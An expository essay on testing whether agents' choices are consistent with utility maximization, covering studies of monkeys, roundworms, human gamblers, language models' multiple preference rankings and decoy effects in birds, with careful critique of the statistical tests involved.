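But the test is easy to pass. If the old bundle lies in the middle of the new budget line, an animal that picks a random point on the line passes half the time. An animal that ignores the change and keeps dividing its presses in the same proportions passes every time. Its measured consumption falls on the lever that now yields less food per press, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The worm experiments have a similar problem.

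### Monkeys trading one juice for another

*Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017) avoided the problem by not using prices. Two rhesus monkeys chose between two bundles on a touchscreen, each with specified amounts of two liquids, and every choice took the same arm movement. One bundle stayed fixed as a reference. In the other, the experimenters set the amount of the first liquid, then varied the amount of the second until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. Repeating this with different amounts of the first liquid gave a series of bundles that the monkey liked as much as the reference. A line through these bundles is an indifference curve.

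Over several months, the experimenters found 921 such points. The slope of a curve gives the rate at which the monkey would trade one liquid for the other. One monkey gave up about two units of blackcurrant juice for one of grape juice, traded blackcurrant and strawberry about equally, and valued blackcurrant above water. When both liquids in the bundle were blackcurrant juice, the monkey traded them one for one, as it should if the method works. For some combinations, the curves sloped upwards, as they would if a monkey disliked one liquid and wanted more of the other to make up for it. Such a monkey might well fail GARP, which assumes that more is better.

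None of the indifference curves for a given pair of liquids crossed. If two had crossed, the monkey would have been indifferent between two bundles even though one contained more of both liquids. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also report that the monkeys' choices were transitive, and that their preferences between pairs of bundles held when the number of bundles on offer changed. This satisfies Arrow's version of the weak axiom, which applies to menus rather than budgets. They also fitted a family of similarly shaped curves to the data, and it correctly predicted indifference points that had not been used in the fitting. This is a stronger result than passing GARP, which requires only that some utility function fits the choices already made.

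These results concern only two monkeys, but each map describes a single animal. The map shows only average behaviour, because Pastor-Bernier and colleagues define a preference as choosing one bundle more often than the other. A monkey can therefore contradict itself from one trial to the next and still have consistent preferences in this sense.

### The worm's budget

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm that eats bacteria and has only 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested whether its choices were consistent with GARP and concluded that it behaves as if maximizing utility. They believe this may be the first such demonstration in an invertebrate.

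The two goods were species of bacteria. Worms grow faster on *Comamonas* than on *Bacillus simplex*, which makes *Comamonas* the better food. The test requires two different kinds of good, not a stronger and a weaker version of the same one. Katzen and colleagues found evidence that the foods differ in kind: worms raised on one ate more slowly when given the other, although they ate both at the same rate when each was familiar.

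A vacuum clamp held each worm by its middle in a small channel, at the border between two streams of liquid, each carrying one of the foods. The worm could swing its head from one stream to the other. *C. elegans* swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded every contraction for 12 minutes.

The contractions served as money. Each contraction takes in a roughly constant volume of liquid, so doubling the density of the bacteria doubles the number of cells the worm gets for it. The price of a food is therefore 1/d, where d is its density. A contraction spent in one stream can't be spent in the other, so the worm has to trade one food off against the other, as a buyer on a budget does.

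Worms differed widely in how often they swallowed, so Katzen and colleagues measured consumption per contraction. Write f for the fraction of a worm's contractions that took place in the better food, and d_H and d_M for the densities of the better and the poorer food. Then the worm's bundle is

h = f·d_H of the better food and m = (1 − f)·d_M of the poorer food.

At prices of 1/d_H and 1/d_M, this bundle costs f + (1 − f) = 1, however the worm feeds. The budget line contains all the bundles the worm could reach by dividing its contractions differently. The calculation does not depend on the total size of the meal, although the worms also swallowed faster when the food was denser.

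The experimenters varied the two densities to create seven budget lines. They tested two groups of worms, one of which had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. In both groups, the fraction f rose as the better food became relatively denser. The worms preferred the better food when the densities were equal, but spent most of their contractions on the poorer food when the better one was dilute enough. Experience with both foods increased the preference for the better one.

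When Katzen and colleagues plotted the average bundle on each of the seven lines, neither group violated GARP. To check that this was not due to chance, they simulated 100 million data sets with the same averages and errors and found no violations.

### A test of averages

The seven lines make a weak test. Katzen and colleagues calculated that an agent choosing f at random on each line would pass with probability 0.87, so two independent random choosers would both pass about three times in four.

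Katzen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and address it with the 11 budget lines that Harbaugh and colleagues had used, on which a random chooser would pass only 6 percent of the time. They did not test worms on these lines, but predicted their choices from a curve fitted to the choices on the seven lines. The predicted choices contained no violations, and Katzen and colleagues estimated that worms would pass the harder test with a probability of at least 0.98.

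The experimenters gave each worm only one budget, to avoid the effects of feeding and satiety. A single choice can't violate GARP, so no individual worm could have failed the test. The test used averages from 203 worms, with 6 to 28 worms at each point, so any utility function those averages reveal belongs to the group.

Averages can be consistent when individuals are not, as with Becker's random shoppers. If every worm chose f at random, the average of ten or twenty worms would be close to one half on every line, and the group would pass even more easily than the single random chooser in the calculation. The real worms were not choosing at random, since their averages changed with the densities. They also came from one laboratory strain and grew up in similar conditions, so they may have differed less than human shoppers do. Still, to show that an individual worm is consistent, an experiment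 would have to give the same worm several budgets.

The experiment also used only two goods, so it cannot test transitivity separately. In experiments with odours, adding a third option has sometimes changed worms' preferences between the first two.

### Why steering is enough

Katzen and colleagues prove that any agent passes GARP on these budgets if f never falls as the better food becomes relatively denser. For example, suppose the better food has density 1 and the poorer food density 2 on the first budget, and the densities are swapped on the second. The two budget lines cross at ⅔ of each food. To violate GARP, the worm must spend more than two thirds of its contractions on the better food when it is dilute and less than one third when it is dense, which the condition on f rules out.

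The same reasoning works for any two crossing lines. Let the better food be relatively cheaper on line B than on line A. Because the lines cross, its density, d_H, must also be higher on B. A violation requires the agent to choose more of the better food on A than on B. But the agent eats f·d_H of it, and f is at least as large on B, so it eats more of it on B. This rules out contradictory pairs, and with two goods, longer cycles cannot occur without such a pair.

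The predicted result on the 11 budgets therefore could hardly have been different. The fitted curve rises everywhere, so choices calculated from it are bound to satisfy GARP, except where simulated noise disturbs them. (A rising curve is not the only way to pass. Katzen and colleagues show data from a person whose curve rises and falls but who never violated GARP.)

The condition is so weak that a worm with no sense of smell could meet it. If it swung its head evenly and swallowed at a steady rate, f would be one half on every budget. Its choices would satisfy GARP perfectly, and an economist could describe it as maximizing the product h·m, even though it could not tell the two foods apart. As with the rats, the amount eaten changes because of how the experimenter defines prices.

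The same arithmetic affects the worms' demand curves. Katzen and colleagues found that, with the same food in both streams, consumption fell by about 2 percent when price rose by 1 percent. But they calculate consumption as contractions times density, and price is the inverse of density, so a worm that swallowed at a constant rate would show a fall of about 1 percent. The rest of the fall reflects a change in behaviour, since the worms swallowed faster in denser food.

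Katzen and colleagues also found that the worms' choices closely fit a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (βh^ρ + (1 − β)m^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here β is the weight on the better food, and ρ measures how readily the worm substitutes one food for the other. They see the fit as evidence that this function applies well beyond humans. However, they had already described f with an S-shaped curve in which f/(1 − f) equals a constant times a power of d_H/d_M. Maximizing U on the worm's budget gives the same formula, with the power equal to ρ/(1 − ρ). Any agent that follows such a curve will therefore fit the utility function, whatever produces the curve. For instance, a worm that divided its time in proportion to the two densities would appear to be maximizing √h + √m.

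### How the worm steers

The worms swallowed at almost the same rate in both streams, so f depended on how long the head stayed in each. A moving worm swings its head from side to side and bends further towards the side where an attractive smell or taste is getting stronger. This way of steering, called klinotaxis, kept the worm's head in the preferred food for longer.

Smell alone can produce a preference. In a separate experiment, the researchers put a paralysing poison in patches of both foods, so that worms stayed at the first patch they reached. More worms ended up in the better food than in the other, even though they had no chance to compare the two by eating.

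Katzen and colleagues looked for the source of the steering in AWC, a pair of smell-sensitive neurons. These neurons respond when food disappears, and they also responded strongly when the researchers switched the worm from better to poorer food. Earlier work had shown that activating AWC cuts a head bend short, so it is plausible that AWC becomes active when the head swings into the poorer food and makes the head turn back sooner.

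AWC is a natural place to look for a stored utility of food in the worm's brain. Its activity did not correlate with the utility of the chosen bundle, with how strongly the worm preferred the better food, or with any other measure of value the researchers tried. It was greatest when the two foods were about equally dense. AWC is only one of 12 pairs of food-sensitive neurons, so other neurons, or several together, might still represent value. But the proposed steering mechanism would work even if none did, as long as the combined signals bend the head further towards a food as its relative density rises.

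Katzen and colleagues reply that revealed preference theory does not specify how an agent maximizes utility, and they suggest that this way of steering may be an adaptation that lets a very small nervous system do so. That is a fair answer on the "as if" reading of utility. But they also infer from the worm's consistency that it is pursuing something it values, on the grounds that nothing else would be worth maximizing. A worm that couldn't smell would pass the same test without valuing either food above the other. The worms prefer one food at equal densities, and experience strengthens this preference. These findings are better evidence that the worms value the foods differently, and neither depends on GARP.

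It is also unclear what the worms would be maximizing. A worm that wanted as much food as possible would stay in the denser stream, and one that wanted only the better food would stay in the stream that carried it. On a simple model, a worm maximizing growth would also stay in the denser stream, because worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the poorer one, a difference too small to make the less dense stream worthwhile at any of the densities tested. But the worms usually fed in both streams. They may benefit from a mixed diet, or from checking whether something better has appeared on the other side. Katzen and colleagues also mention that the worm may not be able to reverse a head bend quickly enough to stay in one stream. If so, part of the apparent taste for variety in the fitted utility function would come from this physical limit.

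## Telling an inconsistent preference from a noisy one

Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong option from any pair 10 percent of the time. An experimenter offers it each of the three pairs once. Its choices form a cycle if it errs only on the pair A and C, which happens 8.1 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). They also form a cycle if it gets that pair right and errs on the other two, which happens 0.9 percent of the time. So an agent with transitive preferences shows a cycle in 9 percent of triples. An agent that flips a coin for every pair shows one in only 25 percent, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. One pass through a triple therefore does little to distinguish the two agents.

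Adding options and counting the cycles can misrepresent how far an agent is from a perfect ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine 102 options numbered from 0 to 101, and an agent that prefers the higher number in every pair but one, so changing one answer would make its ranking perfect. If it takes 0 over 2, its choices contain one cycle. If it takes 0 over 101 instead, they contain 100, since every option in between completes a cycle.

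Experimenters ask the same questions many times and record how often the agent picks each option. But transitivity is a condition on preferences, so they have to restate it as a condition on frequencies before they can test it.

### Transitivity for choice frequencies

Write p(A over B) for the probability that the agent picks A from the pair of A and B. Researchers use three main conditions:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if p(A over B) and p(B over C) are both at least ½, then p(A over C) is at least ½.
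- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: if p(A over B) and p(B over C) are both at least ½, then p(A over C) is at least as large as the larger of them.
- *The triangle inequality*: p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1.

Each condition must hold however we label the options. The table shows how often the agent must choose A over C to satisfy each one.

| A over B, and B over C | Weak | Strong | Triangle inequality |
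|---|---|---|---|
| 60% each | at least 50% | at least 60% | at least 20% |
| 90% each | at least 50% | at least 90% | at least 80% |

The strong condition implies the other two, but the weak condition and the triangle inequality do not imply each other. The monkeys that traded juices satisfied the weak condition, and starlings satisfied the strong one in one of the decoy experiments discussed below.

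An agent that chooses by flipping a coin satisfies all three conditions, since it chooses A over C half the time and none of them requires a higher rate. Unlike a well-designed GARP test, these tests cannot screen out random choice, so passing them is no evidence that the agent has preferences. Passing shows at most that we don't need intransitive preferences to explain the agent's choices.

### Errors and changes of mind

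Which condition a transitive agent should satisfy depends on why its answers vary.

The most common model gives each option a fixed utility and adds random noise every time the agent considers it. The agent picks the option with the higher total. Suppose the noise is independent and identically distributed, so that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. Then the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their utilities, and a wider gap never makes the better option less likely to win. If A ranks above B and B above C, the widest gap is between A and C, so p(A over C) is at least as large as the other two probabilities. This is strong stochastic transitivity. In the best-known version, the Bradley–Terry model,

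p(A over B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)),

where u_A and u_B are the utilities. Methods of inverse reinforcement learning that allow for mistakes often use a similar formula.

An agent with a fixed ranking may also find some pairs harder to compare than others. If it errs less than half the time on every pair, it satisfies the weak condition but can still violate the other two. For example, if it ranks A above B and B above C, and errs 10 percent of the time on A and B, 10 percent on B and C, and 30 percent on A and C, it chooses A over C only 70 percent of the time. The triangle inequality requires at least 80 percent. A and C could be harder to compare because they differ in more ways.

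Finally, an agent may make no mistakes at all and still vary its answers, because its ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two meeting places. Out of 30 times each, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The student suspects that her preferences are intransitive. In fact she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings:

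| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni center | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni center |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni center | library |

On two days out of three the alumni center is nearer than the library, on two the library is nearer than the coffee shop, and on two the coffee shop is nearer than the alumni center. Every choice follows a transitive ranking, but the majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can also arise when researchers pool several animals with different tastes.

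But a mixture of rankings can produce only some choice frequencies. Whenever the agent ranks A over B and B over C, it also ranks A over C. It fails to rank A over B on a share 1 − p(A over B) of occasions, and B over C on a share 1 − p(B over C). On all other occasions it chooses A over C, so p(A over C) is at least p(A over B) + p(B over C) − 1. This is the triangle inequality. The advisor's choices satisfy it with equality, since p(A over C) is ⅓ and ⅔ + ⅔ − 1 = ⅓.

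| Why the answers vary | Weak | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with independent and identically distributed noise | holds | holds | holds |
| One ranking, with a different error rate (below ½) for each pair | holds | can fail | can fail |
| A mixture of rankings, without errors | can fail | can fail | holds |

Economists call models that add noise to utilities *random utility models*, but the name also covers a wider class. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, states a theorem that any mixture of strict rankings is equivalent to a random utility model in which the utilities can vary together in any way, as long as ties have probability zero. Only a narrower class, such as models with independent and identically distributed noise, must satisfy the strong condition.

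### Tversky's gambles

The most famous evidence for intransitive preferences comes from an experiment in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). It used five gambles, which in 2007 dollars ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $22.40. At each step, the chance rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by $1.40. A person might ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference is too large to ignore, so the same person might take the likelier prize. Someone who follows this rule prefers each gamble to the next, but prefers the last to the first.

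Each participant chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers hard to remember. Tversky had selected the eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices. He treated a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some participants violated weak stochastic transitivity.

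Iverson and Falmagne challenged Tversky's statistics in 1985. If someone's true probabilities are close to ½, chance alone can easily produce a cycle in the observed frequencies, and the standard significance test misestimates how often this happens. With a corrected test, only one participant's violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

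Regenwetter and colleagues also object that even a genuine violation of the weak condition would not show intransitive preferences, because the advisor's choices violate it too. They tested the triangle inequality instead. With up to five options, the choice frequencies satisfy every triangle inequality exactly when some mixture of strict rankings could have produced them. With more than five, many more conditions are needed. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one triangle inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues count only one of these cases as statistically significant and another as borderline (p = 0.05). Since Tversky had picked the participants most likely to fail, these results are weak evidence against transitivity.

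They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. One set of gambles was Tversky's, converted to current dollars. A second had cash prizes and equal expected values, to make the choices harder, and a third offered gift certificates for things like sandwiches and movie rentals. The students chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, and the experimenters played out one of their choices for real. Only two of the 54 sets of choices significantly violated the triangle inequality, and a test at the 5 percent level would produce two or three false alarms on average. However, both violations came from the same student, each with p below 0.01, which is harder to explain by chance than two isolated failures. This student may well have had intransitive preferences or made more errors on some pairs than on others.

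According to the companion paper, only about 5 percent of all possible combinations of choice probabilities for five gambles satisfy the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues also simulated 1,000 agents with randomly selected probabilities that violate it, and the test detected 76.6 percent of them. But randomly selected probabilities may not resemble those of a person with intransitive preferences. An agent that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but errs on a third of its choices, follows each of those preferences two thirds of the time. Those are the advisor's frequencies, so no amount of data on pairwise choices would reveal the intransitivity.

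Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments that had collected many choices from each individual. Four of the 12 birds in one experiment significantly violated the triangle inequality, but none of the five people in the other did.

### Looking at whole passes

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agrees that the evidence for intransitivity is weak but argues that the triangle inequality cannot settle whether preferences are transitive. He imagines an agent that goes through the three pairs 100 times. On 66 passes it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and on the other 34 it makes the opposite choices, so every pass is a cycle. But overall it chooses A over B 66 percent of the time, B over C 66 percent and A over C 34 percent. These frequencies satisfy the triangle inequality and are almost the same as the advisor's.

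Birnbaum recommends recording the answers from each pass together. If the student had offered his advisor all three pairs on the same day, she would never have produced a cycle, while Birnbaum's imaginary agent produces one in every pass. This works only if the agent's ranking stays the same throughout a pass. If the advisor moved to a random building before every choice, her answers would form a cycle in a third of passes ((⅔)³ + (⅓)³ = ⅓), more often than a coin-flipper's would.

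Regenwetter and colleagues disagree with Birnbaum about how quickly preferences change. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that every choice is independent of the others, and they put unrelated gambles between the choices to make this more plausible. Birnbaum assumes that the agent's true preferences, transitive or not, stay fixed during a pass and that only its errors are independent. He can estimate the error rate by asking the same question twice in one pass. An agent that errs with probability e contradicts itself with probability 2e(1 − e), so contradictions on 18 percent of passes would imply an error rate of 10 percent.

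These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. In another of Birnbaum's invented examples, the choice frequencies easily satisfy the triangle inequality, but the same cycle appears on 71 of 200 passes, whereas independent choices would produce it on about 55. If true preferences are fixed within a pass, the data fit an agent whose true preferences are cyclic on about two thirds of passes, and they fit transitive preferences with errors badly.

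Birnbaum reports that real data fit independent errors better than independent choices. This makes the new experiment weaker evidence for transitivity, but it doesn't mean people's preferences are cyclic. *Risky decision making* (2016) notes that several attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment, including some by Birnbaum and his collaborators, did not find the pattern Tversky reported.

Other researchers still think the pattern is real. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor describe a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, which can produce transitive or intransitive preferences. The model fits most individuals well in six replications of Tversky's task, and many of them violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicts. It has an advantage over a mixture because it predicts which cycle will appear, but a mixture can also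 produce these violations.

Sulis (2025), in *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making*, goes further and compares the insistence on transitivity to a cognitive bias. In one of his examples, he prefers french fries to pasta, but after a week of fries at every meal he wanted anything else, even pasta. A mixture of rankings easily accounts for this, since his preference depends on what he has been eating and need not be intransitive at any moment.

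### Language models with more than one ranking

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven fairly small models with public weights. In each of four tasks, each model compared every pair from a list of 50 items. Two tasks were factual comparisons of city populations and isotope half-lives. In the other two, the model chose the funnier of two jokes, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on human moral judgements.

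Language models are sensitive to presentation, so Chawla and colleagues used four wordings of each prompt, showed the items in both orders and labelled them with random letters. They then ranked the items by how often each won. For every triple A, B, C in that order, they measured how far the probability of choosing A over C fell below the level that strong stochastic transitivity requires. They compared the average shortfall with that in simulations where every answer came from a single ranking plus sampling noise. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

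Mixing different prompts could create such cycles by itself, as mixing the advisor's teaching days did, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order. They still found significant violations in every combination of model and task they report, but the violations varied widely in size. The typical shortfall was about 9 percentage points larger than in the simulations for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but only 0.02 points larger for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The smallest violations deserve little weight, especially since the simulations approximate differences in utility by differences in how often items win, which works best when the utilities are close together.

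Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong condition, but they use "random utility model" only for models with independent and identically distributed noise. A single ranking with correlated noise can violate the condition. For example, an agent's ratings of two puns might rise and fall together, so that it compares puns with each other more reliably than it compares a pun with a long story. Rejecting the strong condition therefore doesn't establish that the agent has several rankings, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate correlated noise from a mixture of rankings.

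To test the mixture idea more directly, they fitted a model with up to five rankings, each with its own utilities and its own probability of choosing by coin toss. They withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those answers from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations. This is better evidence for several rankings than the failure of strong transitivity is, because a model that had fitted noise would predict the withheld pairs badly.

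The number of rankings is much less certain. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five, and several of its estimates for real models are between four and five. The main analysis pools the answers to all the prompts, so some of the rankings may come only from particular prompt wordings. For some models, the method found only one ranking even though they violated the strong condition. For example, OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest violations on half-lives, at nearly 8 percentage points, but the mixture put all the weight on a single ranking. Something other than a mixture, such as correlated noise, must explain that case.

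Several rankings need not mean several sets of values either. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st of 50 in its main ranking but third in two others, which together carried 41 percent of the weight. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, but interpret the several rankings in the moral task as competing values. The choices alone can't justify treating the two cases differently, since confusion about what a moral question means could also produce several rankings.

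### Which ranking is the utility function?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single utility function. Fitted to the advisor's choices, it gives all three meeting places the same utility, because each wins half of its comparisons overall. It therefore predicts that she chooses each place in a pair half the time, when she actually chooses one two thirds of the time and the other one third. It also makes her look indifferent, although she has a strict preference every time she chooses.

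Her utility depends on the distance from where she is standing, so a single utility function fits all her choices once the observer includes her location in the description of the options. An observer who doesn't know what makes the ranking change cannot do this. Chawla and colleagues have no such explanation yet for their models' rankings, and they suggest looking for one in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

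Another option is to use only the most common ranking. In the human answers to the Moral Machine, Chawla and colleagues found one ranking with 59 percent of the weight, which tends to protect children and pregnant women, and another with 26 percent, which tends to protect doctors, executives and people who obey the law. These answers come from many people, so they don't show that any individual holds both rankings. If one agent had this mixture, using only the main ranking would ignore the other 41 percent of the weight. It would also misdescribe what the agent's users get, since any single answer may come from a less common ranking.

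Averaging the utilities would take all the rankings into account, but it requires a common scale. The Bradley–Terry utilities don't provide one, because their spread reflects how consistently the agent chooses. If the agent follows one ranking almost perfectly and another with many errors, the first gets larger differences in utility and counts for more in the average, even if the agent cares equally about both. Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament and suggest that alignment may be partly a problem of governance. On that view, someone has to decide how to combine the rankings, and the agent's choices don't determine how.

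Choices between pairs of options may not even reveal which rankings are in the mixture. Suppose one agent ranks the options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, while another ranks them B, A, C half the time and C, A, B the other half. Given any pair, both agents choose each option half the time, as a coin-flipper would. But if an experimenter offered all three options at once, the agent that sometimes ranks A first would choose A half the time, and the agent that always ranks it second would never choose it.

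## Adding an option: decoy experiments with animals

Experiments on transitivity mostly offer two options at a time, and those choices can't show what an agent will do when a third option is added. Alpha covers this case for an agent that always makes the same choice from the same options. Animals rarely do, so biologists test two versions of IIA that apply to choice frequencies.

### The constant-ratio rule and regularity

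P(x | M) is the probability that the agent picks x from menu M, and N is a larger menu that contains all of M.

- The *constant-ratio rule*, which Luce proposed in 1959, requires that P(x | M) / P(y | M) = P(x | N) / P(y | N) for any two options x and y in M.
- *Regularity* requires only that P(x | N) ≤ P(x | M) for any option x in M. Adding an option never raises the share of an option that was already there.

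Suppose an agent picks A over B 60 percent of the time. When C is added as a third option, the agent picks it 20 percent of the time. The table shows three ways the remaining 80 percent of choices might be split between A and B.

| Menu | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | Constant-ratio rule | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 | – | – |
| A, B and C | 48% | 32% | 20% | 1.5 | holds | holds |
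| A, B and C | 55% | 25% | 20% | 2.2 | fails | holds |
| A, B and C | 65% | 15% | 20% | 4.3 | fails | fails |

Under the constant-ratio rule, adding C shrinks the shares of A and B by the same factor, here 0.8, so neither can grow. An agent that breaks regularity therefore also breaks the constant-ratio rule. But an agent can break the constant-ratio rule without breaking regularity, as in the split of 55 to 25. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) also make this point in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*.

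The difference matters for agents whose rankings vary. An agent might choose an apple over a banana on half of all days and the banana on the other half. If a second, equally good apple is added to the menu, the two apples split the apple days, so the agent chooses each apple 25 percent of the time and the banana 50 percent. The ratio of the first apple's share to the banana's falls from 1 to ½, although the agent follows a ranking every day. Regularity still holds, as it does for every mixture of rankings, because an option ranked first in a larger menu is also ranked first in any smaller menu that includes it.

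An agent that breaks only the constant-ratio rule may therefore be maximizing a utility function that changes from day to day. If it breaks regularity, no mixture of utility functions fits its choices, provided that the mixture was the same with and without the decoy. Much of the dispute over decoy experiments with animals is about whether this condition holds.

### What the decoy is for

A decoy experiment starts with two options, each better than the other in one respect. Experimenters call one the target and the other the competitor. They then add a decoy that is worse than the target in at least one respect and better in none, but better than the competitor in one respect. Researchers call such a decoy *asymmetrically dominated*.

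If every option has a value that doesn't depend on the menu, the decoy may attract a few choices by mistake but cannot make the target more attractive. An agent that judges options by comparing them may respond differently. In a simple model that Rath and colleagues describe, each option earns a point for every other option it beats. The target and the competitor tie, so without the decoy the score is 0–0. Only the target beats the decoy, so adding the decoy puts the target ahead 1–0. The target's score therefore depends on the whole menu, and an observer who measured it on one menu could not use it on another.

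Luce once said that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated. In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto showed that people violate it by choosing a target option more often after the experimenter adds a decoy. The effect has been less reliable since then. Some experiments found no effect or the opposite one, and one that used movies as options found an effect of exactly zero.

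Rath and colleagues suspect that in some failed experiments the decoy was not dominated in the way the experimenter intended. Suppose the target is a rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. Someone who compares sides finds the decoy shorter than the target but wider than the competitor. Someone who compares areas finds it smaller than both (40 against 50), so it favours neither. Rath and colleagues recommend testing the pairs first: people should nearly always choose the target over the decoy, but choose the competitor and the decoy about equally often. Biologists face the same difficulty because they have to guess which features of food an animal compares.

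### Flowers and raisins

In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) offered sixteen wild rufous hummingbirds artificial flowers that differed in nectar volume and sugar concentration. The table's rates of energy gain for these flowers come from the reply by Schuck-Paim and colleagues, described below.

| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Net energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
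| Target | 15 microlitres | 40% | 81.9 joules per second |
| Competitor | 45 microlitres | 30% | 92.0 joules per second |
| Decoy | 10 microlitres | 35% | 59.5 joules per second |

The decoy held less nectar than either of the others, but its nectar was sweeter than the competitor's. Bateson and colleagues therefore expected it to help the target. Instead, adding the decoy strengthened the birds' preference for the competitor over the target. The competitor ranked above the target with or without the decoy, and the decoy ranked last. Seven birds broke regularity, six of them by choosing the competitor more often when the decoy was present. That requires a large shift, because the decoy attracted about 20 percent of the choices. A bird that had picked the competitor 60 percent of the time without the decoy would have to give it more than three quarters of the choices that didn't go to the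 decoy.

Bateson and colleagues concluded that the birds could not be giving each flower a fixed value. But the direction of the shift does not fit easily with the usual account of decoys. The energy figures suggest one reason, which is that a bird judging flowers by the energy they yield would find the decoy plainly worse than both alternatives, and the decoy would give the target no special advantage.

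Another much-discussed experiment, published in 2001, offered gray jays, which hoard food, raisins inside tubes, on the assumption that reaching further into a tube feels more dangerous. One group made 25 choices between one raisin and three raisins, both half a metre in. The other group made 25 choices between two single raisins, also half a metre in. Both groups then chose between one raisin at 0.3 metres and three raisins at 0.7 metres. The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deep for three. The birds had met the extra options earlier, not on the final menu, but on a strict reading of IIA those options should have been just as irrelevant.

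### How a decoy can change an animal's diet

An animal has to learn what the options are by trying them, whereas a researcher can tell a person. In a foraging experiment, trying an option means eating it, so if the menus differ, the animal will have eaten different food by the time it chooses.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that changes in an animal's state can make its choices look inconsistent. They give the analogy of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences aren't circular, because her state has changed between the choices.

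They tested the idea on European starlings, which pecked coloured keys for food. Each key delivered a certain amount after a certain delay, followed by a 60-second pause before the next trial. The two main options were a large reward after a long delay and a small reward after a short one. Each bird had one of two decoys at a time.

| Option | Food units | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the pause |
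|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Food per second of delay predicts starlings' preferences well. By that measure, the main options are equally good and the decoys equally poor. But over a whole session, the slow decoy supplies four times as much food as the small one, so a bird trained with the slow decoy will be less hungry.

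The design also tests the hunger explanation against the psychological theories. The slow decoy matches the large reward in amount but takes longer, so the large reward dominates it, while the quick reward does not. Counting wins therefore favours the large reward. The range effect, another proposed mechanism, also favours it, because a difference matters less when the options are more spread out. The main options differ in delay by 6 seconds, which is the entire range when there is no decoy. The slow decoy extends the range to 16 seconds, so the quick reward's advantage is only 37.5 percent of it. On both theories, starlings should like the large reward more with the slow decoy and less with the small one.

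Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared the same birds' preferences between the two main options under a high-intake and a low-intake treatment, in three conditions.

| Condition | Birds | Preference for the large reward | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, but extra food in the amounts the decoys would have supplied | 10 | stronger when intake was low | F = 12.1, p < 0.008 |
| Decoys, with intake free to differ | 6 | tended to be stronger when intake was low | F = 7.4, p = 0.06 |
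| Decoys, with intake equalized | 6 | no detectable difference | F = 0.2, p = 0.68 |

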